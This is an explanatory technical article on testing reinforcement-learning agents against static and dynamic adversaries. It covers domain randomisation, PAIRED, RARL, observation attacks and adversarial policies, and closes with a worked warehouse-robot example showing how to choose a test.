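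A tolerance can also distinguish between policies that perform equally well under the conditions they were designed for. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting factory parts, one designed for a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time and the other for a machine that is right about 90 per cent of the time. With its own machine, each policy passes roughly one in a hundred faulty parts. But the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error before it passes too many faulty parts, at least when the acceptable share passed is below about half.

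## Adversaries used on trained neural agents

Exact evaluation needs a finite model, and a simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds doesn't have one. Researchers testing neural networks therefore search for harmful conditions, often by training a second network to find them. This search can miss the worst case, making an agent look more robust than it is.

Some of these adversaries fix their choice for a whole episode (one run of the task), while others choose again at every step. They also differ in whether they see the agent's state, and in whether they control the physics, the agent's actions, its sensor readings or another player. Most of the experiments use small robots, such as Ant and Hopper, in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

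### Physics drawn once per episode

Domain randomisation involves chance and no hostile choice. At the start of each training episode, the program draws the simulator's parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction, from a distribution $p(\xi)$ and keeps them until the episode ends. The agent learns to maximise its average reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ V^{\pi}_{\xi} \right]$$

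A static adversary would replace the average with a minimum over $\xi$. Either way, the agent can't see $\xi$ but can gather evidence about it, as with the hidden coin that nature cannot change. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that methods that vary physical parameters typically hold them fixed within an episode, unlike methods that apply external forces.

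*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) uses domain randomisation to train a recurrent policy entirely in simulation for use on a real robot hand. Its automatic version starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to an end of its range and runs the policy, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly.

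To test each policy, the researchers had the hand attempt a fixed sequence of 43 face rotations and cube flips ten times. Sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces.

| Training | Mean number of successful moves | Trials with at least half the sequence | Trials with the full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
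| Automatic ranges, several months at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

Only the first two rows compare the methods fairly. In a simpler task, turning a block, two policies had equal training time. The policy trained with ranges set by hand averaged 2.7 successes in a row, and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3.

OpenAI's explanation is that a network with memory, trained in enough different environments, learns to adjust to the one it is in. In simulation, the researchers erased the policy's memory or randomly chose new physics settings partway through an episode. The policy took longer to make the next cube flips, then sped up again. On the real hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, though the researchers did not measure this. Perhaps its memory didn't yet hold enough information about how the cube moved.

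The test with redrawn physics shows that the policy can recover from one random change. A dynamic adversary could change the physics again as soon as the policy had adjusted, and could choose the change that made the policy's latest inferences most misleading. OpenAI didn't test this, but it did vary conditions within episodes during training. It drew some of the observation noise once per episode and some at every step, and it used untrained random networks to imitate an adversary's disturbances.

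### Environments chosen by a designer

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which replaces the random draw of environments with a learned choice. One network designs environments for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates the protagonist's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score.

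Suppose the designer can choose among three mazes, in which the two agents earn the following scores.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route to the goal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| No walls | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A designer that minimised the protagonist's score would wall off the goal, which would teach the protagonist nothing. PAIRED's designer instead leaves a long route to it. PAIRED is therefore a way to find useful training environments, which need not be the worst cases in the set. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the designer as in effect an adversarial policy over the environment's parameters.

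In PAIRED's formal model, the designer chooses a sequence of parameters for a given policy, one for each time step. The designer doesn't react to events in the episode, so it most resembles Nilim and El Ghaoui's time-varying nature. In the maze experiments, though, the designer places the walls before the episode starts and can't move them afterwards, so the adversary is static in practice.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, search for the worst fixed environment directly. They observe that most recent deep methods build on the dynamic model, although in practice users mostly want robustness to conditions that stay constant during an episode. Their algorithm, IWOCS, trains an ordinary agent in one environment, finds the environment in which the resulting policy does worst, trains another agent there, and so on. After each round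 it combines the value functions of all the environments $j$ so far:

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{j} Q^*_j(s,a)$$

The new policy takes the action with the highest $Q$. IWOCS stops when the policy's worst-case value matches $Q$'s prediction. On standard robot benchmarks, a neural version of IWOCS was competitive with the best robust methods.

The combined $Q$ can be too optimistic, because each $Q^*_j$ assumes that the agent will act optimally for environment $j$ from the next step onwards. In the guessing game with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, an agent that knows the coin earns 9. If it first guesses the less likely side and then guesses optimally, it earns $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.2$, so $Q$ is 8.2 for either guess. But a policy that always guesses heads earns only 1 if the coin favours tails. Both coins are already on the list, so searching for a worse one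 doesn't help. Zouitine and colleagues base their method on results for rectangular sets and memoryless policies. The coin affects both guesses at once and a robot's mass affects every state and action, so neither fits the (s,a)-rectangular case.

### Disturbances chosen at every step

Pinto and colleagues introduced Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) in 2017. A second network, the adversary, receives the robot's state at each step and applies a force, such as a push on the foot of a one-legged robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and training alternates between the two networks. The limits on the force serve as the uncertainty set.

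In 2019, Tessler and colleagues had the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In their "noisy" version, the robot carries out a mixture of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b$$

In the "probabilistic" version, the robot carries out the adversary's action $b$ with probability $\alpha$ and the agent's action $a$ otherwise. Suppose the agent chooses a torque of 1, the adversary chooses −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the noisy version, the robot always applies 0.8. In the probabilistic version, it applies 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise. The average torque is 0.8 in both versions, but one full reversal may be enough to make a robot fall.

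*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) limits the agent's action and the adversary's separately. The agent's action lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary can add at most 0.25 to it in either direction. If the simulator instead cut off the sum at 1, an agent that always pushed as hard as possible could cancel any extra push in the same direction. The paper also trains several adversaries at once, so that the agent doesn't learn to resist only one kind of disturbance.

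Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the adversary alter the agent's observations within a fixed limit, but not the physics. The robot's true position is unaffected, but the agent acts on false readings, so its problem is partially observable even if its sensors normally report the full state. In 2021 they pointed out that once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which the agent's reactions are part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning can train the adversary. They also alternated between training the agent and the adversary, and found that recurrent agents could be more robust than agents without memory.

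This is still how researchers test robustness to false observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three learned attacks and trains each separately for every agent it tests. One learns to predict the value of the agent's actions, and the other two learn policies for altering its observations. All the agents are small networks with two layers of 64 units and no memory. When rewards are discounted, an attacker gains nothing from remembering the past against these or any other memoryless agents.

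### Opponents trained against a frozen agent

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues let the adversary control only another player's body, not the physics or sensors. They froze an agent that had learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play), then used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. In one game, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86 per cent of the time, often by collapsing on the ground in an odd posture without touching the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time, so the blocker had been winning mainly through what the runner observed.

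Later work applied the same idea to Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97 per cent of games at superhuman settings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program.

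An opponent in the game is a dynamic adversary, since it can respond to everything it has seen so far. It is limited to legal moves or to the forces its simulated body can produce. A tester doesn't need to specify a range of probabilities, but can't tell from the result how the agent would cope with worn joints or faulty sensors.

A frozen agent gives the opponent time to learn its weaknesses. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, analyses what happens if the agent keeps learning too. The opponent's policy $\theta_t$ in episode $t$ depends on the agent's last $m$ policies, including its current policy $\pi_t$, and the agent tries to keep its "policy regret" over $T$ episodes low:

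$$\max_{\pi}\; T\, V^{\pi,\rho(\pi)} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} V^{\pi_t,\theta_t}$$

Here $\rho(\pi)$ is how the opponent would eventually respond to an agent that always used $\pi$, so the comparison accounts for how the opponent would have played against a different policy. Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. If the number of episodes increases by a factor of 100, total regret grows about tenfold, so average regret per episode falls to about a tenth.

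The theorem assumes that a small change in the agent's policy causes only a small change in the opponent's response. A worst-case nature violates this assumption. In the game with two coins, it switches from one coin to the other as soon as the agent's probability of guessing heads passes ½. The result is also purely theoretical, with no experiments on neural agents.

An agent may also adapt within an episode. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) describes agents that keep several policies and shift weight among them based on recent results. The researchers tested them against attackers that changed at regular intervals, ranging from 1,000 steps to 100, and against attackers that changed at random. The adaptive agents earned more reward than both rival methods at every interval. Unlike these attackers, a dynamic adversary could wait until the agent had shifted its weight and then switch.

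### How much of the difference is about time

The table sorts these adversaries by what they control, how long each choice lasts and what they see.

| Adversary | Controls | A choice lasts for | Sees during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Physical parameters | One episode | Nothing |
| PAIRED, in the mazes | Layout | One episode | Nothing |
| RARL | Forces | One step | The state |
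| Altered actions | Part of each action | One step | The state |
| Altered observations | Sensor readings | One step | The true state |
| Trained opponent | Another player | One step | Its own observations |

An adversary can act at each step without being dynamic in the formal sense. After training, a RARL adversary without memory responds to a given state in the same way each time the robot returns to it, so in effect it fixes one distribution for each state and action, as a static adversary does. A robot's mass under domain randomisation is also static, but it is a single number that applies in every state.

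The main difference between the two is therefore often whether nature's choices in different states are linked. For example, if an agent has to swing a pendulum upright, an adversary that sets the mass at each step can make the pendulum heavy on the way up and light on the way down. It needs no memory for this, because the state includes the direction of movement. No fixed mass has the same effect, so the adversary may do more harm than any real pendulum could, even though it always responds to a given state in the same way.

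An adversary that sees only the physical state may miss the best moment to act against a recurrent agent, because that moment can depend on the agent's memory, as it can with a finite-state controller.

### Comparisons on the same task

In *Crossing The Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared two kinds of random variation by training policies in simulation and testing them on a real robot arm. They trained some policies with simulator parameters that were drawn once per episode, and others with fixed parameters and a random force at every step. The tasks were to reach a point, push a block to a goal, and tilt a plate to slide an object to a goal. The table gives success rates on the real arm, from 21 attempts per policy in the first two tasks and seven in the third.

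| Variation in training | Policy has memory | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Parameters, once per episode | No | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Parameters, once per episode | Yes | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Forces, at every step | No | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Forces, at every step | Yes | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |

For policies without memory, random forces did at least as well as random parameters in all three tasks. The gap was large in pushing, but in reaching it was five attempts out of 21, which could be chance. Valassakis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that random forces are no worse overall and much easier to set up. They tuned the forces within a few hours but needed several days for the parameters.

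Memory didn't help on the real arm, though it had helped with OpenAI's robot hand. This is possibly because the episodes lasted only six to eight seconds, or 60 to 80 decisions, which may be too short to learn much about the physics. The researchers also suggest that more tuning might have helped. In a separate test, a network that tried to infer the simulator's parameters from recent movements was off by an average of 11 to 13 per cent of their range. Different combinations of parameters can produce the same movement, so the data may not be enough to tell them apart.

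This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how long a choice lasts, because the two methods varied different things. The random parameters method included sensor noise and delays, which the random forces method did not. Adding them to the random forces method lowered its success rate in pushing from 0.81 to 0.38. Neither method used an adversary, and the final test was on a real robot whose physics was roughly constant.

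Robust-learning benchmarks often test agents only under constant conditions. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) offers six robot tasks with up to three uncertain parameters each, and evaluates its baseline agents in static environments. The static and dynamic models are easily confused, even in this paper, which describes an adversary that may choose the transition probabilities at each time step and calls this the static model.

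A study by the same team comes closer to a direct comparison, because it tests the same trained agents under both constant and changing parameters. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, limit how fast nature can change the physics. If $\psi_t$ contains the physical parameters at step $t$, then

$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L$$

With $L = 0$ the parameters stay fixed, and with a large $L$ nature can choose them freely at each step. The researchers scaled each parameter to range from 0 to 1 and trained an adversary with $L = 0.001$ against each finished agent. Over a 1,000-step episode, this adversary can move one parameter across its range at most once. For the static test, they ran each agent five times at each of 1,000 fixed settings.

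The table below shows results for Ant, a four-legged robot whose torso mass and two leg masses are uncertain. TD3 is a standard learning algorithm without robust training, and M2TD3 is a version that trains against the parameters that most reduce the agent's estimated value. The last row is M2TD3 trained against an adversary that changes the parameters slowly.

| Agent | Average over fixed settings | Slowly changing adversary | Worst fixed setting |
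|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 | 2,259 | −124 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 | 7,247 | 20 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 4,348 | 960 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 5,622 | 2,323 |
| M2TD3, slow changes in training | 7,367 | 7,181 | −271 |

Which of domain randomisation and M2TD3 ranks higher depends on the test. Domain randomisation scores about 1,600 points higher against the slow adversary but about 2,300 points lower at the worst fixed setting.

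For all twelve agents on all five robots in the study, the worst fixed setting gave a lower score than the dynamic adversary. This is consistent with the rule that a dynamic adversary is at least as harmful as a static one, because the dynamic adversary in the study is slow and may never reach the worst fixed setting. Its scores for Ant are close to the average over fixed settings, as if it usually started from a typical setting and had little time to move away. The static scores may also be somewhat too low, because the lowest of 1,000 noisy averages is partly due to bad luck.

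The same study tested whether more information helps the agent against slow changes. The table shows average scores over the five robots, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1.

| What the agent sees | Training based on M2TD3 | Training based on RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 2.90 | 1.46 |
| Current state, previous state and action | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Current state and true parameters | 3.07 | 2.54 |

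Seeing the true parameters helped in both cases, but remembering one step helped in one and hurt in the other. Zouitine and colleagues note that one step may not be enough to identify the parameters. They did not test recurrent agents, which could combine evidence from many steps.

There seems to be no published experiment that isolates the difference between static and dynamic adversaries for neural agents. Such an experiment would have to keep the agent, the parameter ranges and the adversary's information the same, and vary only whether the adversary can choose the parameters more than once.

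## Choosing an adversary for a test

No experiment settles which adversary to use, so a tester with a trained agent and a pass mark has to choose by reasoning. The simplest rule would be to always use the dynamic adversary, because it is stricter.

### Is the dynamic test a safe default?

The argument for this policy has three steps.

1. A dynamic adversary can do anything a static one can, by making the same choice at every visit.
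2. So if a policy provably scores at least 0.6 against every dynamic adversary, it also scores at least 0.6 against every static adversary with the same uncertainty set.
3. So a tester who is unsure which adversary is right should use the dynamic one.

Step 1 is true by definition for an adversary that may choose anything in the set, but the adversaries used in tests are often more limited. The slowly changing adversary that Zouitine and colleagues trained did less harm than the worst fixed setting. The three attacks in *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing agents against false observations, are also limited because they don't plan ahead. They compute a new error at every step to damage the agent's current decision as much as possible.

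One of the library's defences replaces each observation with the average of the last three. If a sensor's errors are +1, −1 and +1, the average error is a third. But if the sensor always reads 1 too high, averaging makes no difference. An agent with this defence could therefore do well against errors that keep changing sign and badly against a miscalibrated sensor. Mohan and colleagues report that averaging performed consistently well across their two environments. Nothing required their attacks to hold an error constant, so this result is weak evidence about constant faults.

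Step 2 is valid, but it needs a proven lower bound. A trained adversary can miss the worst case, so the lowest score it finds is only an upper bound on the worst-case score. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that learned attacks are sensitive to their training settings, and therefore uses a large and varied population of attackers. Testing eight methods in one environment took about 11,056 CPU-hours, or nearly 1,400 per method. Such a search is much more convincing than a single attack, but it still can't prove that an agent passes. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, similarly notes that apparent robustness in earlier work on defences could depend strongly on the test used.

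Step 3 is the weakest. An agent proven to pass the dynamic test would also pass the static one, but the dynamic test may fail agents that would work well. Zouitine and colleagues attribute the very conservative policies that rectangular models produce to the drastic changes these models allow from one time step to the next. The dynamic adversary can also break links between states. Grand-Clément shows that if an adversary picks new probabilities each time a state and action come up, a linked set gives it the same options as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing that linked set.

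A false failure may lead the developer to switch to a policy, such as the fair coin in the guessing game, that has a lower guarantee under constant conditions.

The dynamic test is often no stricter than the static one in practice, as Kraske and colleagues found in all fifteen of their comparisons, and it's much quicker to compute for a finite-state controller. That makes it a good test to run first. If the agent provably passes, the tester can stop. If it fails, the tester should look at how nature caused the failure.

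For a finite-state controller, the calculation gives nature's choice for every pair of state and memory node. If nature's probabilities for each state are the same at every node, a static adversary could have caused the same failure. If they differ, the tester needs to ask whether anything real, hostile or not, could make them differ. Kraske and colleagues mention sensing software whose errors depend on context or on earlier estimates. A camera program that uses its last reading to interpret the next one might well make different mistakes after different histories.

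### When a static test is enough

Many unknowns stay fixed during a run. For example, when experts disagree about a model, as in the multi-environment problems that Bovy and colleagues study, the correct model doesn't change partway through. In a static test, the agent can also score better by working out which environment it is in.

Static failures are also easier to repair. Each one is a single environment, which an engineer can load into a simulator, study and use again after a fix. The verification step in the work of Galesloot and colleagues returns such an environment. A dynamic failure is a rule for responding to the agent, so the engineer also has to run the adversary to reproduce it.

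Random sampling is also more informative when conditions are constant, because there's no obvious distribution from which to draw an adversary's strategies. If an agent passes in all 1,000 randomly drawn settings, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of settings drawn the same way, provided that each score is accurate. The operator may want to know this even though it doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

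The main objection to a static adversary is that the conditions it holds constant can change, as when wheels wear down and mechanics replace them. How much this matters depends on the agent's memory. If the agent clears its memory after every episode and conditions hardly change within one, then each episode is a separate static problem. The static guarantee then applies to every episode, even if conditions change a lot over a year, as long as they stay within the uncertainty set.

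If the agent's memory covers a longer period than the one in which the environment stays constant, the guarantee can fail badly. In the game with two biased coins, an agent that follows the majority of past results can expect about 89 right guesses in 100 rounds. If someone swaps the coin for the other one after round 50, even without malicious timing, the agent can expect only about 52, because the new results take roughly another 50 rounds to outweigh the old ones. Relying on old results helps the agent in the static test, which can't show how slowly it notices a change.

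Opponents that react are harder to represent. A static adversary can represent a person with fixed habits only if the state includes everything those habits depend on. It can't represent someone who learns during a shift that a robot always gives way.

### What a pass or a fail means

Suppose the pass mark in the guessing game is 0.6. The ¾ plan passes the static test with 0.625 and fails the dynamic one with 0.375. To see what the two verdicts mean, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the values of $p$ after signals 1 and 2. The plan's chance of winning is

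$$0.625 - \tfrac{1}{4}(p_2 - p_1)$$

The plan passes the static test because it wins often enough whenever $p_1 = p_2$, but it fails the dynamic test because it doesn't win often enough when $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2 = 1$. The formula shows that, between these cases, the plan meets the pass mark as long as $p_2$ exceeds $p_1$ by no more than 0.1. In the jammed valve example, the engineer can therefore measure whether the valve's chance of freeing itself differs by more than 0.1 between the two colours of the warning light.

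No agent can guarantee more than 0.5 against the dynamic adversary, so the developer can't fix the dynamic failure by finding a better agent. The operator would have to lower the pass mark, narrow the uncertainty set or give the agent better sensors. A test report should therefore include the robust value or an upper bound on it, like those of Krale and colleagues.

A pass mark can also be too easy to meet. In one of the RockSample problems that Kraske and colleagues analysed, the worst possible sensor error rates reduced the policy's value by about 35 per cent. If the operator tolerates a loss of 45 per cent, the policy passes whatever the sensor's error rates, so the operator learns nothing about the sensor from the test.

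The table shows what each result establishes when both tests use the same uncertainty set.

| Result | If conditions are constant | If conditions can change |
|---|---|---|
| Proven pass, static test | The agent passes | Unknown |
| Proven pass, dynamic test | The agent passes | The agent passes |
| Failure found, static test | The agent fails in that setting | The agent fails if conditions stay at that setting |
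| Failure found, dynamic test | Unknown | The agent fails under that pattern of changes |
| Search finds no failure, either test | Unknown | Unknown |

A tester can often avoid the harder static calculation. Let $L$ be a proven lower bound from the dynamic test and $U$ the lowest score found in any fixed setting. The agent passes both tests if $L$ is above the pass mark and fails both if $U$ is below it. The choice of adversary can affect the verdict only if the pass mark lies between $L$ and $U$.

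A pass also holds only for the disturbances in the set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against observation errors of one fixed size were robust at that size, but much less so at significantly larger or smaller ones. Passing a test that uses only errors of one size therefore doesn't establish robustness to smaller errors, although a proof covering all errors up to that size would.

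### A selection procedure

Published test tools offer some help with the choice. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of over sixty tasks in which the user specifies what a disturbance affects and whether it acts at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. The example test specification in *RoAd-RL* lists the size of the errors, the attack and the defence, but not how long an error lasts. Neither paper explains which duration to choose. The steps below are one way to decide.

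1. **Name the source of variation.** "Slip probability between 0.1 and 0.3" is not enough, because worn wheels and a wet floor could both produce it. Gu and colleagues separate changes in the robot itself from disturbances in its surroundings, such as wind, friction or human intervention. That is a useful checklist, but it doesn't settle the next step. The distance to a table belongs to the surroundings and may never change during an episode.
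2. **State how long it stays fixed.** The usual answers are one step, one episode or the whole deployment. It's also worth stating whether one value applies everywhere, as with a worn wheel, or each place has its own.
3. **State what it can react to.** It may react to nothing, to the current state, to the history or to the action the agent is taking now. If it can react to the current action, the agent moves first in the order of play.
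4. **Check what the agent remembers, and which resets erase it.** Memory includes the internal state of a recurrent network, a stored map, a calibration estimate and any learning that continues after deployment. Even a filter that averages the last three observations counts.
5. **Choose the stickiness.** If the source stays fixed for at least as long as the agent's memory lasts, use full stickiness, and treat the time between two resets as one run. If it can change at any time, use zero stickiness. If it can vary at first but then settles, use partial stickiness.
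6. **If the answer to step 2 or 3 is uncertain, report both values**, with the assumption behind each.

For a memoryless agent that sees the state, with discounted rewards and an (s,a)-rectangular set, tests against static and dynamic adversaries give the same value, so the tester can use whichever is quicker. The tester can't assume this for worn wheels, because one level of wear affects many states, so the set isn't (s,a)-rectangular.

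There is little evidence on step 2. Gu and colleagues had a language model choose false observations for a simulated four-legged robot, and found that attacks every 100 time steps did more harm than attacks every 500. But the robot also faced five times as many attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the duration of each choice matters.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot passes the same packing station twice during each delivery. Each time, it must decide in advance whether to leave extra room on its left or its right. The second time, it leaves room on the side where it needed room the first time. It clears its memory after each delivery. To succeed in the test, it must have at least a 0.6 chance of choosing the correct side the second time.

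Three things could determine whether the robot needs room on its left or right. Wheels worn on one side make the robot slide that way, a slippery strip of floor has the same effect, and a co-worker may step out from either side. Suppose that in each case the probability that the robot needs room on the left is either 0.9 or 0.1.

| Source | Can it change between passes? | Can it react to the first pass? | Stickiness | Chance of choosing correctly, worst case |
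|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn wheels | No | No | Full | 0.82 |
| Floor friction | Yes | No | Zero | 0.18 |
| Co-worker | Yes | Yes | Zero | 0.10 |

The wheels stay the same during a delivery, like the coin that nature must keep, so the chance is 0.82 and the robot passes. Mechanics replace wheels only between deliveries, when the robot's memory is empty, so a replacement doesn't affect the result. If a software update let the robot keep its memory all day, a mechanic might fit wheels worn on the other side between two passes that the robot treats as connected. The chance would then be 0.18, and the tester would have to repeat the test with a wheel change included.

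For the floor, the choice depends on when the slippery strip can move. If someone may mop between the two passes, the strip can move from one side to the other, and the chance is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The mopping doesn't depend on what happened on the first pass, so nature's choice shouldn't either. An ordinary dynamic test would let nature respond to the first pass and give 0.10. If a spill can appear at any time before the first pass but then stays put until the delivery is over, partial stickiness is the right choice and the chance is 0.82 again.

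The co-worker can see the robot and remember the first pass, so one who wanted to cause trouble could usually step out from the other side the second time. That gives a worst-case chance of 0.10. They could also watch which side the robot is leaving clear, so the agent should move first in the test, and then even a robot that chose at random would be right only one time in ten. But most people are not saboteurs and walk where there is more room. If observations showed that staff take the clear side at least 70 per cent of the time, whatever happened before, the worst-case chance would be 0.7 and the robot would pass. The test would still be dynamic, but with a more realistic uncertainty set.

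The tester could put all three sources into one model, because the stickiness rule of Bovy and colleagues can treat each variable differently. However, their definition has a single nature, with one set of observations and one order of play. If the co-worker can see the robot, the state of the floor can also depend on what the robot does, and the strip may become slippery just as the co-worker steps out. The combined test still gives a valid lower bound if nature has every power that any of the sources has. If the robot fails it, testing each source separately can help show whether the failure depends on this coordination, but passing all the separate tests doesn't rule out a harmful combination.

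If the tester can't find out when the cleaners work, the report should give both floor results, 0.82 if the strip stays where it is during a delivery and 0.18 if it can move between passes. Retraining wouldn't be enough in the second case, because no policy can guarantee more than 0.5. The operator could fit a wet-floor sensor, or ban mopping on the route during deliveries, which would make the static assumption true.
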